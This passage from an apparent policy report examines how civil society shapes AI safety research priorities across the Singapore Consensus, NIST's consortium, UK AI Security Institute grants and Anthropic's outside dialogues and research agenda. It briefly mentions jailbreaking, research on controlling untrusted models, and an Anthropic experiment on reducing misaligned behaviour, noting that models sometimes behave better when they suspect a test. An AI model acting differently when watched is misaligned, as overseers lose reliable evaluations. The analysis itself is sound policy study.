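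The seven subjects do not include military use, which the Convening explicitly criticised. The diplomatic setting may explain the difference, since the Convening did not need Chinese or American officials to agree, but without the comments this is a guess.

The Singapore Consensus includes some contentious points. The 2025 edition reports that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, which shows that a document can include a dispute by describing it. The 2026 chapter on the same risk omits that passage. The 2026 edition adds a warning that a rights group might well have written. It describes "pluralism washing", in which developers adjust a model to reflect diverse views but ignore deeper problems of bias and power.

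Still, the rule makes it easier to keep a question off the list than to add one, because a few determined objectors can show that a point lacks broad agreement, while creating that agreement takes more than a few determined supporters. This favours participants who are content with the existing agenda over organisations that came because something was missing from it.

### Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report

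Civil society reviewers of the second *International AI Safety Report* had even less influence. According to Bengio and colleagues, subject experts read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 governments and international bodies, to senior advisers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". They had full discretion over the content, so the reviewers were consulted but could not require changes. This independence is sensible in a scientific review, since otherwise companies could also insist on changes.

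By then the writers had settled the scope. The 2025 edition of that report had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel is looking at the wider effects. Bengio says the narrowing followed extensive consultation, but he does not say who asked for it. Reviewers such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had argued at Bletchley Park for studying the full range of harms, could correct the text on cyberattacks, but the report had no chapter on discrimination for them to review.

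The listing of NASSCOM, a trade association, as a civil society reviewer is harder to explain as a mistake, because Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers separately. They may have put it with civil society because it is not itself a company. It is also one of the few bodies among the 30 that clearly represent a membership.

The reviewer list understates the part some nonprofits played, because their staff also worked on the text. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter, and the writing group included people from Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Concordia AI. Five organisations appear on both the reviewer list and the Singapore list of 2026: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, AI Safety Asia, Digital Futures Lab and The Future Society. Organisations that can supply a specialist to write a chapter can contribute to both documents in a way that a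 patient group or a union usually cannot.

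## Government AI institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The Singapore Consensus recommends research but cannot fund it. The AI institutes that the United States and the United Kingdom set up in November 2023 have staff, budgets and access to some models before release. As parts of government, they also have duties to the public that a laboratory does not, such as answering requests for their records. The American institute gathered outside organisations into a consortium, while the British one involves them mainly through grants.

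### Who joined the American consortium

The US AI Safety Institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It followed from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. On 2 November, NIST invited organisations, in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, to join a consortium that would support the institute. They had 75 days to send a letter describing the expertise, data, models or products they could offer. NIST received more than 600 letters. It promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

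NIST (2024) published the first member list that February. It has 224 names, excluding one duplicate. About half are companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a seed producer, Beck's Superior Hybrids. Universities, trade associations and research institutes make up much of the rest. Membership later passed 280.

Unlike the Singapore Consensus, the consortium included representative organisations. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, joined as a provisional member. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination, also joined, but no patient group did.

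Consortium members worked in five groups covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability tests, red-teaming, and safety and security. Much of their work was advising on guidance that NIST wrote. Federal News Network called the consortium an advisory group, which seems about right, since members had an ongoing role but NIST made the decisions.

The institute arranged its most sensitive work separately from the consortium. In August 2024, according to NIST, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research into their models' capabilities and risks. A union that joined the consortium was not a party to those agreements, so membership gave it no say in which dangers the institute looked for in an unreleased model.

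### What members signed

Every member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners share work. Congress created these contracts in 1986, largely to help industry use government research, and the default terms reflect that purpose. A partner normally keeps the patents on what its own employees invent, and the government gets a free licence for its own use. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that a partner gives it. It can also withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work from freedom of information requests for up to five years. It may contribute staff and equipment but may not pay its outside partners.

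These terms suit a company, which can show NIST a test method without revealing it to competitors. A union has little use for patents and few trade secrets to protect. It is more likely to be short of staff time, which the agreement cannot fund, whereas even FP7 covered half of a civil society organisation's research costs.

The agreement now also restricts what members can say. In 2024 NIST published statements from members about joining, and Mica Endsley of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society discussed its membership in a Federal News Network interview. NIST has since amended the agreement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, members may describe the consortium publicly only in a fixed three-sentence passage. They may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST the draft of any outside article, such as an op-ed, for clearance.

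A bank can accept NIST's restriction on statements about the consortium, but a representative organisation has to tell its own members what it argued for on their behalf and what resulted. A civil rights group could presumably still criticise a company's product or the government's AI policy, but it could not announce that a task group had rejected its proposal. Part of the restriction is reasonable, because companies might use their membership to imply that the government endorses their products. NIST could forbid that without stopping consortium members from reporting on the work.

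### What outsiders asked for in 2024

On 13 September 2024 the institute's leaders and staff heard from academics and civil society organisations at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Alondra Nelson, who had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley Park, co-moderated the session. It was part of the preparation for the first meeting of government AI safety institutes, held in San Francisco that November.

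The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations. Most were universities and research institutes, and six were other kinds of civil society organisation, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The National Fair Housing Alliance was the only representative organisation.

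The participants wanted the institute to explain its mission more clearly, report how a model reached a result as well as the result itself, and help outsiders see whether developers had changed their models after a test. They accepted that security risks could be far-reaching, but asked the institute to also study harm from current uses of AI, such as biased language models or failures in a water supply. One participant argued that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and so is not a property of the model itself. Evaluators would therefore have to test models where people use them.

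The most practical request was for a shared harm-reporting system. The institute could supply templates and pool the reports in a database for independent researchers to analyse, and governments could offer civil society organisations incentives to contribute. A helpline charity could then add a new kind of harm to the list without attending a meeting.

Other requests would have been harder to act on. Some participants suggested that governments stop asking civil society to describe harms and instead examine how AI shapes power between sectors and communities. That is a legitimate subject, but it is hard to see how it would change the work of an evaluator at a standards agency. The case for including linguists and anthropologists was more concrete. A model that misunderstands the nuances of a less common language may be easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safeguards.

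The session was strictly a consultation, and the hosts' summary records no commitment by the institute. The meeting's confidentiality rule barred participants from revealing who had said what. A new president took office four months later.

### From safety to "super intelligence"

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered that AI systems be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement in early March. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". According to Biometric Update, NIST told members to remove those terms from their own objectives, which would interfere more directly with their research. Smith's narrower account fits better with NIST's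 later calls for members, which list the expertise it wants.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing AI, and would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST renamed the consortium almost a year later, as MeriTalk notes. On 29 May 2026 it announced that the NIST AI Consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting American AI. Existing members did not need to reapply but had to sign the amended agreement.

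NIST also announced six task groups. One drafts standards, another writes templates for documenting AI systems, and a third shares methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks. A fourth supports a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts, which at least overlaps with what the 2024 participants wanted.

The group on evaluation methods is the most promising for civil society. Its task is to "identify and prioritize gaps, barriers and open questions" in the science of evaluation, using input from different sectors and kinds of organisation. That is close to priority-setting, although NIST did not say in its announcement who will rank the gaps and questions or how. The group on bias is less promising because it works with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. People wrongly refused a loan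 or a benefit are therefore no longer the obvious beneficiaries of NIST's work on bias.

By 20 October 2026 NIST had rewritten its call for consortium members around "super intelligence", a term it now applies to topics ranging from security flaws to explainability. NIST no longer asks for expertise in AI safety, fairness or socio-technical methods, all of which it sought in 2023. It still asks for expertise in workforce skills, which a union could offer. NIST warns that the consortium's activities may change with the government's priorities. Despite the promise to be open and transparent, it gives the complete list of activities only to members.

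The NIST member list of the same date has about 190 names. The table compares four kinds of civil society member and leaves out think tanks and some smaller nonprofits.

| Kind of organisation | February 2024 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unions | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | None |
| Civil rights and community groups | Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership, Leadership Conference Education Fund, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI, UnidosUS | Black in AI, Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI |
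| Privacy and digital rights groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Future of Privacy Forum | Center for Democracy and Technology, Future of Privacy Forum, World Privacy Forum |
| Technical safety nonprofits | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research, SaferAI, SecureBio | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research, SaferAI |

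Three of the six unions and community groups on the 2024 list are missing in 2026, compared with one of the seven technical nonprofits. About 40% of all the names on the list are missing, including Bank of America, Pfizer and Hugging Face, so the unions and community groups left at only a slightly higher rate than the list as a whole. NIST gives no reasons for the departures. Some organisations may have refused the amended agreement, and others may have lost interest or closed. The technical nonprofits were unusual in that nearly all of them stayed, probably because the remaining work on measurement suits them.

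Civil society organisations can still apply to join at any time. NIST screens them and accepts suitable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. This prevents officials from simply picking the organisations they favour, but it doesn't ensure a balance between companies and the people affected by their products. An organisation must also have technical expertise, data or a product to offer, and its agreement must name every employee who contributes.

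Biden's executive order had shaped the original agenda, and the consortium could only advise on it, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the Trump administration discarded priorities the members had negotiated. An elected president also has a better claim to direct a federal agency than an advocacy group does. But the 2025 changes show that an advisory role offers little protection. No partner had a vote, so the new administration could change which expertise the consortium sought without anyone's agreement.

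### How the UK institute chooses its priorities

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of the taskforce that Rishi Sunak funded, and it is part of the government's science and technology department. Ministers decide its remit, and its staff choose research questions within it. Much of its own work is on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and loss of control over AI systems.

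The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government renamed the institute, it also said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). The civil society participants at Bletchley Park had issued a statement asking for almost the opposite, but ministers did not have to follow it.

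Outsiders have more influence over which projects the UK AI Security Institute funds. Its *Grants* page describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Applicants may suggest their own topic if it fits the institute's remit. If the first application succeeds, a member of the institute's staff helps the applicant revise the full proposal. This could help a charity that has never written a research bid, but it also gives the institute a second chance to steer the project towards its own interests.

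The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grant holder has reported on agreed milestones. This can leave a small organisation short of cash, as late payments did in FP7. The institute will consider paying in advance only in exceptional cases.

### Who won the British grants

The institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, was announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, before the institute's remit changed. It funded research on risks that arise as AI enters infrastructure, public services and other parts of society. The Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025, is larger and narrower. It funds work on stopping AI systems from acting dangerously against their developers' intentions. The table combines figures from the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the institute's later announcement of the alignment awards, and the UK government's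 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | 60 |
| Size of each award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Total | At most £4 million | Over £27 million |
| Money from laboratories | None announced | £5.6 million from OpenAI, plus support from others including Anthropic and Microsoft |

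Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment for the systemic grants. More than 150 outside reviewers produced the shortlist. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the proposals on merit and likely impact, and the institute made the final choice. Having so many reviewers makes it hard for one clique to control the shortlist, but the institute had already chosen the theme.

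Universities appear on 17 of the 20 awards. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research; Newton's Tree, a health technology company; and, with a partner, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. No union, rights group or patient group appears on the list. Some may have worked with the researchers without being named, since the list shows only the project leads and their organisations.

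The range of subjects was much broader than the range of award holders. Projects covered disinformation during security incidents, AI in courts and hospitals, and the privacy of people near someone wearing a smart device. The institute announced them under its new name, so the change of remit had not ended work on the older theme. One strand included AI risk training for union workers, probably through a project led by Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London. The training might well help them, but a union that wanted research on workplace surveillance would have gained more by helping to write the research question, and nothing in the announcement suggests that any union did so.

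The Alignment Project also accepts applications from nonprofits, but it sets the questions in advance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects must help either to design AI systems that do not attempt actions dangerous to collective security, or to prevent such actions when a system attempts them. Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrusted models, could apply without changing its plans. The helpline charity could not get money to study emotional dependence unless it presented the problem as a case of a misaligned system threatening collective security, which would be hard to justify.

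Under the original timetable in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, the first applications were due on 10 September 2025, and applicants were to hear a week later whether they had been shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed. This is very fast for public research funding, and it favours teams that already have a proposal drafted, which few representative organisations do.

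In February 2026 the government announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. It did not say how many were led by civil society organisations. The advisory board's seven members were five academics, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit. None came from a representative organisation.

The same announcement promised a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An organisation that had spent the spring finding research partners would have had to start again with a different scheme.

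### Laboratory money in a public fund

The Alignment Project began with £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. The government has not published how much Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon gave, so the total share from companies that develop AI models could be considerably larger.

This arrangement has advantages over a grant from a laboratory. Academics and nonprofits apply through an open call, and a government institute decides which proposals to fund with advice from expert reviewers. OpenAI probably had little influence on the questions, since the institute published them in July 2025 and OpenAI's support became public only in February 2026. Influence from Anthropic and Amazon is harder to rule out because they were involved from the start.

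The worry is that the laboratories backing the Alignment Project may influence which subjects it funds. They all need methods for controlling their models, so they can support this research without funding work that might embarrass them. The project does not invite studies of whether their products harm lonely teenagers or replace workers. A priority-setting partnership in British medicine would not accept money from a drug company, even for a subject that patients had asked for. The Alignment Project would lose much of its budget, and perhaps some access to models and computing power, if it applied the same rule. It could, however, publish each backer's contribution and state what influence, if any, came with it.

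Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do not solve this problem. British research funders expect reviewers to declare their interests and to stay out of decisions about their own institutions or close colleagues. These rules deal with reviewers who might favour one application over another, so they do not apply when a company benefits from the whole programme, whoever wins the grants.

A company's influence on the advisory board can be hard to judge. The government lists Zico Kolter by his post at Carnegie Mellon University, but he had also joined the board of OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, in 2024. This does not show that he favoured OpenAI, and it would be difficult to assemble a board of leading AI specialists without any ties to companies. But the government should include his OpenAI role in the listing.

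### What outsiders can demand from a public institute

A civil society organisation cannot require Anthropic or OpenAI to release internal records just because it wants to see them, but it can request a government institute's records even if the institute has not invited it to take part in any of its activities.

In March 2025 the conservative Christian legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) used American freedom of information law to request consortium documents and other US AI Safety Institute documents containing words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias", from January 2023 to Trump's inauguration. Many digital rights groups would probably disagree with the politics behind the request, but they have the same right to search the institute's records for signs that officials dropped work on discrimination. The law is useful for finding out how officials set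 priorities in the past, but it does not give anyone a role in setting future ones.

Freedom of information law has large gaps. American agencies can withhold classified information, trade secrets and much of the internal advice officials give before a decision. British officials can refuse requests on grounds of national security or commercial interests, although they normally have to weigh these against the public interest. They can withhold information from the intelligence agencies without this balancing test. British law also protects some unfinished research intended for publication. These exemptions cover much of what an institute learns from testing an unreleased model.

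Some of this secrecy is justified, but people can ask why the institute is not studying workplace surveillance without knowing the details of a working attack on a model's safeguards. The institutes could publish the topics they considered and their reasons for choosing among them, while keeping dangerous test results private. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science and backs the Alignment Project, would have no legal duty to answer a request for even this information, because Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency in 2022.

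Legislators can ask questions that a freedom of information officer may refuse to answer, and they sometimes ask about research priorities and funding. In December 2023 leading Republicans and Democrats on the House of Representatives' science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not faced enough outside criticism, and pressed NIST to apply normal scientific standards to any awards. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee asked the British government to name any developers that had refused to let the institute test their models before release, and to publish the developers' reasons. These committees cannot choose a laboratory's research questions, but they take evidence from unions, charities and patient groups, and can question ministers in public.

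## Anthropic's outside dialogues and its institute's research agenda

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can choose whom it consults, whereas a government institute has to answer legislators' questions. In the spring of 2026 it chose mainly religious and philosophical thinkers. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), published on 19 May, describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Most of the talks were about Claude's character. Anthropic had published a list of research questions on 7 May, which it drew up without the involvement of these thinkers.

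### Whom Anthropic invited

On 30 and 31 March, 15 Christian scholars met at least four Anthropic staff in San Francisco. One of them, Greg Cootsona, heads AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, and described the meeting in its *Near the Room Where it Happens*. A meeting in late April added participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and seminars on AI and human flourishing, counts more than a dozen such meetings.

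Churches and other faith bodies are civil society organisations, and some have far more members than any union. But Anthropic seems to have picked the participants as individuals rather than as delegates. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, got his invitation through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names. He can explain Catholic moral thought well, but he has no authority to commit Catholics to anything.

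Official delegates would not have solved the problem of representation either. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part in a roundtable on common principles for AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that religious communities "see priorities differently". Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports an anthropologist's warning that such efforts can favour some traditions and distort others.

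### What they talked about

Much of the discussion concerned Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers for contributions to the January version, so some outsiders had commented before the dialogues began. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches the ethics of AI in Israel, sent Anthropic a 35-page critique. He told The Indian Express that he had asked whose values the company meant to give the model (*Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*).

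The March group discussed what Claude should tell a user in despair. Anthropic's staff said that at another meeting, a Catholic had wanted Claude to remind the person that they are a child of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the trouble was attachment and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. The helpline charity from the earlier example would probably ask instead which reply makes a teenager less likely to come to harm, which a study might answer but theology cannot.

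Participants at an April gathering considered how to train Claude to reduce loneliness rather than make it worse. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, describes the gathering in *I went to Anthropic’s ethics gathering* (Religion News Service, 2026).

Some sessions covered whether Claude might be conscious. The New York Times reported that Anthropic also wanted to persuade participants to take this possibility seriously. Navon told The Indian Express that staff implied they thought Claude was very likely conscious. Charles Camosy, a professor of medical humanities who also took part, denied that the company had pushed anyone towards a view. Navon and Camosy may have attended different sessions, so both accounts could be accurate.

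Anthropic promised little in return. It hopes the talks "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and which behaviours it evaluates. Choosing which behaviours to evaluate sets research priorities, since the company knows less about behaviours that nobody evaluates. Anthropic promised to test what it had heard and share what it learned, but it gave participants no vote and no deadline for an answer.

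### The reminder experiment

Anthropic has described one experiment that grew out of the dialogues. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants repeatedly discussed how much a person's moral growth depends on others. Someone under pressure to act against their values can turn to a mentor or sponsor, who acts as an external conscience. Anthropic's staff wondered whether something similar would help a model.

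They gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Anthropic reports that Claude called it just before consequential actions and often noted its own conflict of interest. With the tool built into Claude's decision loop (the repeated cycle of choosing an action and seeing the result), the company found "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal evaluations. Anthropic does not explain whether Claude could choose when to call the tool in those runs or had to call it every time.

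Anthropic gave no numbers. It did not name the model or the evaluations, quote the reminder, or report whether Claude became worse at ordinary work. Readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is without the rates of misaligned behaviour and the number of runs. A company could fairly describe a fall by half as marked, but the number of runs needed to detect one depends on the starting rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% of runs to 20%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 runs with the tool and 80 without. For a fall from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 of each.

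The result is believable because Anthropic had found something similar before. *The capacity for moral self-correction in large language models* reports three experiments in which sufficiently large models avoided some harmful outputs when researchers instructed them to. The dialogue seems to have added the idea of letting the model ask for the instruction when it needs one.

Anthropic says it is still working out how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning runs to four versions of the task. The figures below are invented.

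| Version | Claude stops to call a tool | Claude sees the reminder | Misaligned runs per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | No | No | 200 |
| Tool that returns a neutral sentence | Yes | No | 120 |
| Reminder that appears automatically | No | Yes | 180 |
| Tool that returns the reminder | Yes | Yes | 100 |

With these figures, the pause prevents 80 misaligned runs per 1,000 and the reminder only 20. The idea of an external conscience would then matter less than plain advice to stop and think. The neutral tool would also need a neutral description, because telling a model that it can consult its ethical commitments already reminds it of them. This design would not rule out a third possibility, that a sudden mention of ethics could lead a model to treat the situation as a possible test, since models sometimes behave better when they do.

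Anthropic planned to share more results "soon". By mid-November 2026 it did not appear to have published them in a paper or post, although some could be in the long safety reports that accompany its models.

The scholars clearly influenced the choice of topic, at least by supplying the analogy. Anthropic then designed and ran the experiment, chose the evaluations and decided what to publish. The scholars were also academics rather than representatives of a faith body, so the experiment is better evidence for talking to specialists in other fields than for involving civil society.

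### Input on values and input on research

Anthropic had asked the public about Claude's values much more systematically in 2023, when it ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The two organisations recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

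Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The organisers kept statements that had support in both groups, which stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to disabled people.

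Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, including disability. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from the exercise, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was one principle from more than a thousand statements, but anyone can trace it from the participants to a released product, which nobody can yet do for the 2026 dialogues.

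Neither exercise asked people what Anthropic should study. People who help write a principle about lonely users influence how Claude answers those users, but helping to set research priorities would let them ask how many users are lonely, whether Claude makes them lonelier, and whether that question deserves staff ahead of another. Anthropic may even overlook the need for this second kind of input if a well-written principle about loneliness reassures it before anyone has checked whether the principle works. The Polis method would suit research questions just as well, but Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it for them.

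### Who wrote the Institute's agenda

Anthropic has published a list of research questions about AI's effects on society. Earlier in 2026 it set up the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, one of its founders. The Institute brought together Anthropic's teams for testing dangerous capabilities, studying how people use AI and tracking its economic effects. Anthropic called the Institute "a two-way street" that would engage with workers and industries facing displacement, and with worried communities. What the Institute learned from them would inform its research.

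Anthropic (2026) published the agenda on 7 May, after developing it with its own staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. The announcement does not mention any workers or communities who helped. Anthropic welcomes feedback and promises to revise the questions based on its conversations, so outsiders can comment on a finished list, much as they could on the drafts of the Singapore Consensus.

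The agenda lists 35 topics in four areas, counting each entry as one topic. This table paraphrases one question from each area that an outside group might well have asked.

| Area | Topics | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic diffusion | 12 | How much influence do workers have over changes to their jobs? |
| Threats and resilience | 6 | Does AI make surveillance cheaper, more effective or both? |
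| AI systems in the wild | 11 | How can people avoid losing critical thinking skills as they defer to AI? |
| AI-driven research and development | 6 | Who should be able to slow AI research that is speeding itself up? |

The union that wanted research on workplace surveillance would at last find its subject on a research agenda, which includes whether AI will lead to larger firms with more reason to monitor their workers systematically. The agenda addresses the helpline charity's concern less directly. It covers how to measure AI's effects on behaviour but does not mention emotional dependence.

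Anthropic's staff evidently did not need a union to identify surveillance as a topic, but they might have needed one to decide how much it matters. The agenda does not rank its topics or allocate money to them, so surveillance could stay on the list for years without anyone studying it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The Trust exists to protect that purpose, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a special class of stock for the Trust, which lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. Anthropic announced that the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

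The Trust therefore has more formal power than any civil society organisation in the cases so far, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Under the company's plans for a stock market listing, its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, a broader power than NDTV Profit describes.

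A vacancy can also weaken the Trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive breaks ties. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the planned listing to put more pressure on the arrangement.

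The trustees do not represent the public the way a union represents its members. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and Kahn reports that Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. No patient group or union had a vote on their appointment, and none can remove them. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

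Anthropic also hired the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who stepped down as a trustee to take the job. This was not improper, but a trustee who might later work for Anthropic has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Barring former trustees from company jobs for a few years would help.

### What outsiders can apply for

People who want to work on the Institute's questions can apply for a paid four-month fellowship with mentoring from its staff. The fellowship suits researchers who are already interested in one of the questions, but it offers little to an organisation that wants to add a question or change their order.

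Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects. The company set five priorities: AI in the workplace, help for people changing jobs, income support, workers' stakes in growth, and public investment. It is more likely to fund projects that fit these priorities, but it also invites ambitious proposals that do not.

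The fund is open to universities, research institutes, policy research organisations, and nonprofits with a record of running large field experiments. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, which allows for roughly 7 to 40 grants, and the fund will not directly support anything below $1 million. Even that minimum is several times the largest award from the UK institute's Challenge Fund. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage. This is a fair reason, but the minimum rules out most representative organisations as lead applicants, even if they have good research questions.

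A union could still take part as a partner. The fund invites experiments that compare workplace AI designed jointly with workers and their organisations against systems that managers impose. Such experiments could test whether participation improves results, and most arguments about participation lack that evidence. The fund also invites research on taxes on computing power and automation, which could cost Anthropic money, so not all the priorities suit the company. But Anthropic chose them, and they concern how society should adapt to AI rather than how Anthropic should build it.

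Outsiders had the most say over research questions in a much smaller scheme. In spring 2026, Anthropic let a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, the technical safety nonprofit, design their own studies of how people use Claude. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. This protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch, because outsiders cannot check Claude's answers against what people wrote.

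Anthropic could review the studies for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and content that could help with misuse. It had no other say over the findings, and the contracts let researchers publish results that embarrass the company. Anthropic could use the accuracy review to dispute unwelcome conclusions, though there is no sign that it did. METR chose to estimate how much time coding agents save. A helpline charity could use the same method to find out how often users tell Claude that they have nobody else to talk to, if Anthropic selected the charity and the charity had someone who could run the analysis.

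### Whether the dialogues change decisions

Participants in the dialogues mostly believed that Anthropic was sincere. Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing", or using ethics to improve a company's image. He told Scientific American that religious thinkers would soon notice if Anthropic were pretending. But he also recalled people asking what to do with the information. Cootsona concluded that there is "no single room where AI decisions are made", and was unsure what would follow even if Anthropic listened to everything he and his colleagues said.

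Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be more useful to judge companies by what they do and the incentives their business creates than by whether they mean what they say. This seems the better approach, because people who listen sincerely can still forget most of what they heard, and a company may make a useful change just to avoid embarrassment. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told The Indian Express that religious language also helps technology companies attract attention and investment. He welcomed openness about the values behind a model because it gives people something to contest, but he did not want a few companies to choose those values.

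Anthropic partly agrees. In May, at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said that a laboratory could not answer some of these questions. In the speech, which Anthropic published, he asked religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to help, but he did not offer them a share in the company's decisions.

The Cosmos Institute argues that Anthropic has thought hard about Claude's character but much less about Claude's effect on its users' character. Its writer asked Clark whether people think better on their own after using Claude. Clark replied that Anthropic had not measured this, though he suggested that Claude could prompt people to form their own views. The research agenda of Anthropic's institute includes a closely related question about critical thinking, but the critics lack a way to get the study done.

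## OpenAI, its foundation and grants to nonprofit organisations

A civil society organisation that cannot get a laboratory to study a question can study it independently if someone funds the work. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has promised much more money to outsiders than Anthropic's research fund has, and its first large round of grants went to community groups that rarely take part in discussions of AI safety. The Foundation also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, whose products those groups might want to study.

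### A grant-maker that owns a laboratory

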